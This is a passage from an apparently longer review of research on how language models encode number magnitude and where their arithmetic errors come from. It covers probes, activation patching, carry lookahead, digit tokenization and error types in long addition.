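Changing the activations is a better way to find out what a model uses. In the addition experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the values of the input numbers remained readable at all later positions in the prompt. Yet patching the activations at the ordinary words between the numbers and the end of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. They describe the values there as "memorized" and not "used". Patching the activations at the digits did change the answer. For 5678 + 1234, replacing the activations of the 5 with those of a 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912,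 the correct five-digit sum of 9678 + 1234.

Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations in the direction that their probe associated with larger answers. This made Mistral-7B's answer larger in up to 73 per cent of 1,000 cases. For 2936 + 3519, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515, which is one digit longer. This suggests that the size the probe reads from the activations has some influence on the length of the written answer. But the researchers applied the push at every newly written token, so the experiment doesn't show that the size represented before the first digit is enough to have this effect.

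Other attempts had weaker effects. Levy and Geva altered one digit in the activations by five, so that 375 should become 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. In Cacioli's experiment on Llama 3, changing the magnitude direction in an early layer shifted comparisons by only 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random changes did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the change had hardly more effect than a random one, so the layers where a probe predicts size best may not be the ones that affect the answer.

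A model can represent a count without using it to answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models how many identical items a sequence contained. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear probe could read the count at every depth tested. Changing the count that the probe read at the end of the prompt left the answer the same almost everywhere. Replacing the full activations in the final layer did change the answer, so the models were using something else in those activations.

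Dai and Fan also found errors that arise before the answer is written. When the sequences grew too long for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, its count was often exactly 100 short. This happened in 32 of 47 errors when it wrote the count in digits, 31 of 62 when it used words and 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. If the model had lost the hundred while writing the number, the format should have made more difference. The model reasons in text before it answers, so it could have made the mistake in that text.

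### How much the exponent errors matter

The probe can miss the exponent in up to 10 per cent of cases. Models can get the size wrong far less often than that. In the GPT-3.5 additions described earlier, only 0.5 per cent of answers had the wrong length or no valid number. If Llama-2's length errors on number series are similarly rare, all of them could fall within the cases where the probe failed. Piskorz and colleagues didn't check whether they do. Their result shows that the model usually has the size in advance, but it doesn't rule out the late-magnitude explanation, which is about the cases where the model gets the size wrong.

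Some of the missing 10 per cent is probably due to the probe. When Piskorz and colleagues replaced their two-part design with an ordinary network of the same width, the error for greedy answers between −1 and 1 rose from 0.0150 to 0.0255 on the same activations. A better design might recover still more. Near a power of ten, a small difference in value can also change the exponent, as with Qwen's answer of 1006 instead of 986. Near zero, a wave can pass from 0.05 to 0.005 in a single step, which changes the exponent too. If the model's samples fall on both sides of such a boundary, there is no single exponent for the probe to predict.

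Llama-2's age is a smaller concern. Piskorz and colleagues repeated the test between −1 and 1 with Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek model. The errors for the greedy answer were between 0.016 and 0.020, close to Llama-2's 0.015. All of these models are small and none is recent. Outside researchers can't run such probes on Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, so the evidence for the strongest models is indirect. It would be surprising if those models had less information about a number's size than Llama-2 while making far fewer numerical errors.

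### What survives of the second premise

The second premise, that a model has no information about a number's size before writing it, is false as a general claim about language models. Before Llama-2 writes any digit of the next number in a series, its activations usually encode that number's order of magnitude. For sums, they encode at least the approximate size.

In a minority of cases, the model may not encode the number's size before it starts writing, and these may be the cases where it gets the magnitude wrong. Nobody has yet shown this by comparing probe readings with magnitude errors answer by answer.

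The premise is most plausible for answers close to a power of ten, where an approximate size isn't enough. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 = 9,999, but 4,998 + 5,002 = 10,000. A model that has computed only that the answer is about 10,000 can't determine whether to start with a 9 or a 1, or to write four digits or five. It must take the last digits into account before it can get the first digit right.

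## Why the first digit of a sum can depend on the last

On paper, people add from the right because each column may carry into the one on its left. For 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the sum is 402. A language model that writes one digit per token has to produce the 4 first, even though that digit depends on a carry that starts in the units. If the second number were 252 instead of 255, the sum would be 399, and all three digits would be different.

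The last column can also determine how many digits the answer has. For example, 9,996 + 3 is 9,999, but 9,996 + 7 is 10,003.

Writing from left to right can therefore cause a second kind of error, mostly unrelated to the size of the answer. A model may have computed that 147 + 255 has three digits but not whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

How far a model has to look ahead depends on the digits. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A column whose digits sum to exactly 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. To find the carry into the first column, the model only has to look to the right until it reaches a column that doesn't sum to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so for random digits, looking one column ahead settles the carry in 90 per cent of cases, two columns in 99 per cent and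 three in 99.9 per cent. A model that writes the units first avoids this search. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that if a column's digits sum to 9 and the written digit is 0, the column must have passed on a carry.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposed that language models look only one column ahead when adding. The first version of the study tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The published version replaced Gemma-7B with two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models added between 2 and 11 numbers, each from 100 to 899, with 5,000 problems for each count. All sums of two numbers had three digits. Prompts contained either no examples or one solved example.

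Researchers used linear probes to try to read all three digits of a two-number sum from a model's activations just before it wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, which use one token per digit, the probes read the hundreds digit well but identified the units digit at most 24 per cent of the time in any layer, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The tens digit was notably easier to read than the units digit. In Llama-3, the probes could read all three digits because that model writes a three-digit answer as a single token.

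The rule works as follows. Let k be how many numbers the model is adding, and t the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. The largest carry that this next column could itself receive is

c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule then considers two possible carries out of the next column:

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

The rule picks one of the two candidate carries with equal probability, adds it to the digits in the current column and writes the last digit of the result. For 147 + 293, the tens digits give t = 4 + 9 = 13 and c_max is 1, so both candidates are 1 and the rule correctly writes 4. For 147 + 255, t is 9 and the candidates are 0 and 1, so the rule is equally likely to write 3 or 4.

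To test this, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, one for each way a carry can or can't reach the hundreds. The table shows the percentage of sums for which each model wrote the correct first digit.

| Carry situation | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
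| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| No carry, but tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

Nearly all the errors fall in the two rows where the tens sum to 9, as the rule predicts. An older study, *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), found a related pattern in transformers trained on arithmetic. Almost all their failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns, and the wrong digits were mostly the first two.

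The published version adds an experiment on Gemma-2-9B. A companion study, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), had looked for neurons tied to each digit position. Its released data for Gemma-2-9B show a clear group for the hundreds, a weaker one for the tens and none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues took the activations of the tens neurons from a sum with a carry out of the tens, such as 347 + 482, and inserted them into a sum without one, such as 347 + 231 = 578. Over 200 trials, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. So the tens column influences the hundreds digit before the model writes the tens. The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller influence from the units.

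Longer tokens move the problem to the boundary between tokens. Llama-3-8B got the first digit right in at least 99 per cent of each of the five sets, but with six-digit numbers it has to write the first three digits before the rest. On six-digit numbers, Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79 per cent of sums without carries, 67 per cent when a carry came directly from the hundreds, and 48 per cent when the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds. Carries can't be this model's only difficulty, since it got at least a fifth of the digits wrong even without them.

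### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4 per cent of the time. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to guess only when the sum is 9:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

This wrongly treats the 19 sums as equally likely. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, but only one pair adds up to 0 and one to 18. With random digits, the rule amounts to a guess in 10 per cent of cases, and half of these guesses are wrong, so its accuracy should be 95 per cent. Requiring three-digit sums, as the dataset does, lowers this only to 94.9 per cent.

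In the first version of the study, Mistral's accuracy on the first digit was 94.6 per cent without an example and 97.5 per cent with one, and Gemma-7B's was 97.1 and 98.0 per cent. The researchers describe these figures as matching 97.4 per cent "almost exactly". Only Mistral's 94.6 matches the corrected prediction. In the other three cases, the models made about half as many errors as the rule would produce. With 5,000 problems, chance shifts the figures by only a few tenths of a point. Accuracy varied more among the newer models, from 92.2 per cent for Gemma-2-2B to 99.2 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The published version calls the rule an upper bound on performance, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds both 97.4 per cent and the corrected prediction.

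On the two difficult sets of the five, the models were right in 68 to 94 per cent of cases, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. A model that used only the tens column could not tell these two sets apart. If it assumed a carry in 70 per cent of cases, for example, it would score 70 on the set with a carry and 30 on the set without. Its two scores would add up to 100 whatever percentage it assumed. Mistral's add up to 148, Gemma-7B's to 167, Gemma-2-2B's to 143 and Gemma-2-9B's to 174, so these models must be getting some information from the units column.

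The probes don't contradict this, because a model could represent the carry without representing the units digit of the answer. For example, 1 + 1 and 7 + 5 both put a 2 in the units, but only 7 + 5 produces a carry.

After the correction, the numbers no longer match, but the finding about where errors occur still holds. The models are unreliable when the digits in the next column don't determine whether there is a carry, though they do better than a blind guess.

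The prediction for four numbers has the same flaw. The carry into a column can be as high as 3, so the next column leaves the outcome open when its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues count 9 such sums among 37 and predict 87.8 per cent accuracy. With random digits, a column's sum is equally likely to end in any digit, so the outcome is open in 30 per cent of cases and the rule should be right in 85 per cent. Four three-digit numbers usually have a four-digit sum, so the relevant column is the hundreds, but the share there is also about 30 per cent. In general, for k numbers up to ten, the corrected accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20. The table compares both predictions, in per cent, with the first-digit accuracy of the models in the first version, without a solved example.

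| Numbers added | Original prediction | Corrected prediction | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65 | 43.6 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 55 | 16.1 | 10.5 |

For sums of four numbers, both models fall below the corrected figure but are closer to it than to the original one. For eight or more numbers, they fall far below the corrected figure. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a lack of such sums in the training data.

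The coin toss is also a poor way to use one column of lookahead. When four numbers are added and the next column's sum ends in 9, a carry of at least 1 nearly always arrives from further right and changes the first digit. A sum ending in 7 would need a carry of 3 to do the same, which almost never happens. When adding four numbers, a model that used only the next column but always chose the likelier outcome would get about 95 per cent of first digits right. Short lookahead therefore can't by itself explain why Mistral and Gemma-7B got only about 80 per cent. They must also have made mistakes with the columns they did take into account.

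### Carries that are almost undecided

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replace the fixed limit of one column with an estimate that gets less precise. They define a carry potential Φ for each position in the answer. It adds up the digit sums of all the columns further right, dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on:

Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + …

Here r_1 is the digit sum of the next column, r_2 that of the one after it, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, so the carry is clearly 1. For 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02 and the carry is 1, while for 147 + 252, Φ is only slightly lower, at 0.99, and the carry is 0.

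The hypothesis is that a model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. If d is the fractional part of Φ and σ the typical size of the noise, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

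Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that one mistake couldn't cause another. The error rate rose sharply near whole numbers, and the formula, with σ at about 0.05, accounted for 80 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.80). At the fifth digit, which they studied most closely, 93 per cent of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would cause.

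At that noise level, the formula predicts a 34 per cent chance of a wrong hundreds digit for 147 + 255 and almost none for 147 + 293. It also explains why models are right more than half the time when the tens digits sum to 9. For random units digits, it predicts 68 per cent accuracy when a carry passes through the tens and 76 per cent when there is none. Gemma-2-2B scored 68 and 75 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, because the noise level comes from a different model and longer sums, and Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits of an answer follow a different error pattern from the digits in between.

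Noise also accounts for part of the decline in accuracy as more numbers are added. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, noise can produce the wrong carry even when the carry potential is halfway between two whole numbers.

Another test separated the carry from the addition within a column. The researchers rebuilt each digit from probe readings of the column's own sum and the carry potential, and got 86.7 per cent of digits right. Using the true carry instead of the probe's raised this to 96.0 per cent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent, so the carry is the weaker signal.

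### In multiplication, the last digit was harder than the first

The earlier study *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that when Llama-2 and Mistral-7B multiply, the first digit is the easiest to write and the last digit the hardest. The reverse should be true if needing later digits were the main problem. The study gave the models two solved examples and then asked for products of numbers with two to five digits. It measured confidence by running each model repeatedly with a random part of the network switched off, and averaged the confidence in the correct digit over ten problems for each combination of lengths.

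In principle, the first digit of a product can depend on every digit of the factors. The square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 starts with 9, while the square of the next whole number starts with 1 and is one digit longer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. For example, 592 × 392 = 232,064 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. The table gives the average confidence in the correct digit for products of two five-digit numbers.

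| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, given the correct earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models get the first digit by rounding. Since 600 × 400 is 240,000, the product of 592 and 392 probably starts with 2. Rounding fails only when the product is close to a value where the first digit changes, which is rare for random factors. So the first digit of a sum or product is usually easy to estimate, even though it can depend on every later digit.

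A model that writes from left to right can still learn to get the last digit right. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training on products of three- to five-digit numbers, got both the first and the last digits right more than 95 per cent of the time, while accuracy in the middle fell to about 10 per cent. The middle digits depend on the most partial products and carries, and rounding doesn't help with them.

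### Whether errors compound

A common argument against autoregressive generation, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others, is that errors compound. It extends the earlier calculation for a hundred-digit number to any text. If each token has an independent probability ε of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − ε)^n. But the formula doesn't specify ε. At one mistake in 10,000 tokens, a model would still write 1,000 digits correctly 90 per cent of the time.

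Gambardella and colleagues doubt that this argument explains their result. The last digit of a product doesn't depend on the other digits of the answer, so mistakes in those digits shouldn't make the last one harder to compute. Yet the models were more confident in the correct last digit when the earlier digits were correct. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a model's activations may differ after wrong digits and that the model then tends to continue with more wrong output.

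The paper's example suggests another contributing cause. At the sixth digit of 592 × 392, both Llama-2 models most often ended the number, and they wrote the correct 4 only about 20 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent trouble with the last digit was therefore a termination error, which can occur even in a model that can compute 2 × 2, the product that gives that digit.

Carries fit the compounding formula better. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are columns whose sum is 9 or 10, so that a small error changes the carry. Such sums are typically about 75 digits long. If a model has the same probability p of making an error at each close carry, it should get exactly i of them right before its first error with probability p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts often followed this curve closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less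 likely to make an error at the last close carry. If p were 2 per cent, a model would get all 15 right 74 per cent of the time. Errors accumulate here because a long sum offers more chances to make one, whereas Gambardella and colleagues described an early mistake that makes later ones more likely.

### When a wrong carry becomes a wrong magnitude

A wrong carry changes one digit by one. In 147 + 255, missing the carry into the hundreds gives 302 instead of 402, which is 25 per cent too small but has the right order of magnitude. The same mistake further to the right causes a smaller error. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 for 127 × 82 looks like a missed carry. The partial products are 10,160 and 254, and adding them without the carry from the tens to the hundreds gives 10,314, but nobody knows whether the model adds partial products.

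The later digits can reduce the error further. When the models in the lookahead study wrongly began the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, they often wrote 391 rather than 301, which brought the answer closer to the correct 401. When they wrongly began the answer to 256 + 142, which is 398, with a 4, they tended to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as the models keeping the answer close to the correct value. If so, the models had a good estimate of the sum's size even when they got its first digit wrong.

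A carry can change a sum's order of magnitude only when the sum is close to a power of ten. For two numbers of equal length, this requires the leading column to sum to exactly 9. If it sums to less, no carry can add a digit, and if it sums to more, the extra digit is certain. When the leading column does sum to 9, checking the second column settles the length unless that column also sums to 9. Both columns sum to 9 in about one in a hundred random sums, and the correct sum then lies between 9.9 and 10.1 times a power of ten.

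In those cases the late-magnitude explanation is correct in a narrow sense, because the model can't determine the length of the answer without finishing the addition. But the resulting error can be small. If a model misses the carry in 9,996 + 7 and writes 9,999 instead of 10,003, the order of magnitude is wrong but the answer is off by only 4. If it gets the carry right but ends the number one digit early, it writes 1,000, about a tenth of the correct value. Stating the number of digits first might prevent the early ending but not the missed carry, because the model needs that carry to count the digits.

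## What errors models make, and how digit grouping contributes

The third premise predicts errors in which the leading digits are right but the number's length is wrong, such as 470 or 47,000 instead of 4,700. These should occur if a model writes the leading digits before it has determined how long the number will be. Researchers have now collected enough wrong answers to check how common these errors are.

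### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie and colleagues tested models on adding two random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They told each model to write just the answer. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and, if a reply contained several numbers, using the one closest to the correct sum. Six models worked without tools: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All six made many more errors as the numbers got longer, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

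Bie and colleagues call these models reasoning models but don't report the settings, so it is unclear how much they reasoned before answering. An instruction to write just the answer limits only the visible reply, so a model may have made its mistake in hidden reasoning and copied it into the answer.

All six models also have successors. The leading models of late 2026 solve nearly all sums of this length when they reason first, but they are still less reliable when they answer directly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on a broad set of tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and format conversion. With reasoning set to minimal, the model got about 37 per cent of the answers wrong on the longer of two ranges of numbers.

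### Misaligned, miscarried and runaway sums

In a misalignment error, the model seems to have shifted one of the numbers by one or more places before adding them. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left, to 5,555,550, gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. They exclude answers that just repeat one of the two numbers. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time. They check only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer.

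An error counts as a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, or if the digit is one too low and that column sums to 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units sum to 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 would be a close-carry error. The column sum includes any carry into that column. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 10 with the carry from the units, so answering 302 instead of 402 is also a close-carry error.

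A runaway error is an answer at least 50 per cent longer than the correct one. For example, if the correct sum is 1234, an answer of 9991234000 is a runaway error because it has ten digits instead of four. Some models generated thousands of digits.

The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that misalignment and close carries explain. The last column contains runaway errors and errors that fit none of the definitions.

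| Model | Misalignment or close carry | All other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 44.4 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the definition of a close-carry error, 8,081 fit only the definition of a misalignment, and 543 fit both.

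### How far off the answers are

Close-carry errors in long sums hardly affect the sum's value. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has about 20 of them. If a model gets half of all 100-digit sums right, the compounding formula (1 − p)^n gives an error probability p of about 3.4 per cent at each close carry, because 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50. The model would get 87 per cent of 20-digit sums right, because they have only about four close carries.

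When p is this small, the first error can fall almost anywhere in the number. If it falls on the 50th of 100 digits, the answer is off by less than one part in 10^48. The answer is wrong as exact arithmetic, but its size is far more precise than any physical measurement.

Wen and colleagues found that in a minority of Qwen3-4B's errors, the model had apparently got the sum of a column wrong, rather than the carry. These errors didn't cluster around borderline carries. Similar mistakes may account for some of the errors in the last column of the table, although Qwen3-4B is much smaller than most of the models there.

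In sums of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues found that close-carry answers usually differed from the correct sum in only a few digits, while many misaligned answers differed in most of them. But a misaligned answer doesn't necessarily have the wrong order of magnitude. If a model shifts 555,555 by one place and writes 5,679,006, the answer is more than eight times too large. If it stops after the first six digits, it gets 567,900, which is about 16 per cent too small. The test compares only the first six digits, so it counts both answers as misalignments.

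### Why shifts come in ones and threes

The typical shift is one token, so how many places a number moves depends on the tokenizer. Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted a number by one place. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted it by three.

This suggests that the models match up the wrong tokens. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a general mechanism that might explain this: attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, may become imprecise when a task involves many similar tokens. The formula the paper derives for the resulting error rate fitted several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Long numbers contain many similar tokens, and a model that picks up a digit's neighbour instead of the digit, then continues from there, would produce a shifted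 sum.

All the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number to the left relative to the second. Bie and colleagues suggest that models may be biased toward treating the first number as longer because people usually write the longer number first.

### Groups of three from the left

Three-digit tokens cause a further problem when the tokenizer groups digits from the left. The table shows the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 split from the left and from the right.

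| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `302` `080` |
| Second number | `352` `945` `6` | `3` `529` `456` |
| Sum | `118` `315` `36` | `11` `831` `536` |

When the numbers in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 are split into three-digit groups from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it, plus any carry. The sums are 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. When the numbers are grouped from the left, the first two tokens give 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the next group makes it 1183. Only 118 fits in the first token of the answer, so the 3 moves to the start of the second. The next group gives 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 after the carry. The first two digits of 153 complete the second token, 315, and its last digit starts the third, 36.

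The digit groups shift because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added. In 8302080 + 1529456 = 9831536, all three numbers have seven digits, so the groups line up whether they are formed from the left or the right.

Singh and Strouse measured the effect in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. Writing all the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

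The researchers tested two other explanations for why commas helped, and neither seems to account for most of the improvement. One was that models are more familiar with commas, which are common in numbers in training text. However, GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs in the same positions, although hardly anyone writes 8#302#080. The other was that commas add tokens, and each extra token gives the model another step of computation. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed well below the level it reached with commas when the extra tokens came from spaces around the plus and equals signs, or from separators after every third digit from the left.

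Without commas, GPT-3.5 failed on most sums whose answer was longer than either of the numbers. In nearly all of these errors, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3, which comes from adding the first pair of tokens but belongs in the second token of the answer. The wrong fourth digits were off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but otherwise looked random.

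These answers had the right number of digits and the right first three digits, so each was less than 1 per cent away from the correct sum. Digit grouping had sharply reduced the model's accuracy but had not changed the order of magnitude of its answers.

When the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 addition problems. In two thirds of these problems, the two numbers had different lengths, so their digit groups stood for different powers of ten. The model evidently handled this mismatch much better than an answer whose grouping matched neither number.

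In nearly all the remaining errors, the last digit of a token was off by one, which is the digit that a carry from the next token changes. This was true of 51 of the 56 errors in sums without commas and 24 of the 25 errors in 1,300 sums with commas. The total number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy.

Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits itself. When examples prompted it to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as if the question had contained commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less, so the grouping of digits in the question matters too. The effect of commas was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

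GPT-5 still showed traces of the problem in 2025. Bie and colleagues found that the model was significantly more accurate when the two numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three. A 30-digit number fills ten three-digit tokens exactly, whereas a number with 31 or 32 digits leaves a shorter token at the end. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied with a period of three digits, but those in the Gemini and Gemma models did not.

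The sum is usually one digit longer than the numbers being added. Two 30-digit numbers fill their three-digit tokens exactly, but their sum usually ends in a one-digit token. Two 32-digit numbers each end in a two-digit token, but their sum usually fills its tokens exactly. GPT-5 added the 30-digit numbers more accurately, which suggests that short tokens in the question cause more trouble than short tokens in the answer.

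### One digit or three per token

Using one token per digit avoids these grouping problems, since the units digit is always a separate token. Yet Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. They suggest that longer tokens may help with alignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels part of the benefit. A 99-digit number takes 33 three-digit tokens but 99 single-digit ones, so longer tokens leave fewer positions to track. The comparison is weak evidence because the single-digit models all come from Google and differ from GPT and Claude in much more than their tokenizers.

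Singh and Strouse wrote that the decisive experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale, training models with 0.9 billion parameters on numbers of up to eight digits, using tokens of one, two or three digits. Single digits gave the best results for adding whole numbers, adding decimals and multiplying whole numbers, with a large lead on numbers longer than any in training. The three-digit groups were aligned by place value, so the mismatch that reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy can't explain why they did worse. In models with 3 billion parameters, results with two- and three-digit tokens improved but were still no better than with single digits.

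A likely reason is the number of combinations a model has to learn. Adding two digits involves 100 possible pairs, while adding two three-digit groups involves a million. A large model trained on a lot of text can learn many more of these pairs than a small one. Yang and colleagues trained each model on a single task, so their result doesn't show which tokenizer is best for a model the size of GPT-5.

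Writing numbers in groups of digits also takes less time and compute, because a model that writes three digits at a time needs about a third as many steps to write a long number. In training, it can process more numbers for the same number of tokens.

### When the length goes wrong

Most benchmarks mark an answer only as right or wrong. Yang and colleagues also recorded how many digits were correct and how far off the length was. For decimals, they add the length errors of the whole-number and decimal parts. For example, if the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321, the whole-number part is two digits short and the decimal part is one digit too long, so the length error is 3.

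When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 added whole numbers, their answers stayed close to the correct length even as the number of wrong digits grew. Similarly, only a small share of GPT-3.5's sums had the wrong length.

The results differed when models had to name the larger of two decimals. On the longest numbers, the answers' length was off by about 30 to 60 digits, while about 60 per cent of the digits were right. Yang and colleagues count missing digits as wrong, so they conclude that the main difficulty in this task was producing the right length.

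This is weaker evidence for the third premise than it looks, because a length error in a decimal often has no effect on its size. Leaving out the last 40 digits of 3.14159… changes the value by almost nothing. Only errors in the whole-number part change the order of magnitude, and the combined figure doesn't separate them from errors after the decimal point. The model also only had to copy the correct answer from the prompt, so stopping too early or too late doesn't necessarily mean it misjudged the number's size.

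### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known numerical error of language models is claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this to tokenizers that group digits, which split 9.11 into `9` `.` `11` and 9.9 into `9` `.` `9`, so that the model compares 11 with 9. Another explanation is that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value, as Levy and Geva argue. Training text may also contribute, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software version numbers.

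Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the format of the prompt can determine whether a model compares two decimals correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly when the prompt labelled the question and answer with Q and A, and always correctly when the same question was followed only by "Answer:". Tokenization alone can't explain the error, because the two numbers had the same tokens in both prompts. The model also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, although they split into tokens in the same way as 9.8 and 9.11.

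Sandoval then copied the attention patterns of one middle layer from the successful prompt into the failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying them in the other direction produced the error. So the model could compare the two numbers correctly, but the prompt's format affected whether it did.

Sandoval's study is narrower than its figures suggest. Each prompt was run 1,000 times, but with greedy decoding, so the repetitions add little information. Only two of the five pairs of decimals caused errors in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked for one of those two.

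Ni's results for newer models don't support the token explanation either. Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 could. Ni attributes the difference to the tokenizers, but Claude and GPT models both appear to group digits in threes.

The model has misjudged the place value of the digits after the decimal point, whatever the cause. The late-magnitude explanation doesn't apply here because both numbers begin with "9.", which fixes the same order of magnitude for both.

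Models can make similar errors when they compare whole numbers. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the tens differed, 94 per cent when the units differed and 92 per cent when the hundreds differed. If the model compared approximate sizes, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect. Llama 3 has one token for each of these numbers, so splitting numbers into tokens can't have caused these errors.

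### A preference for low digits

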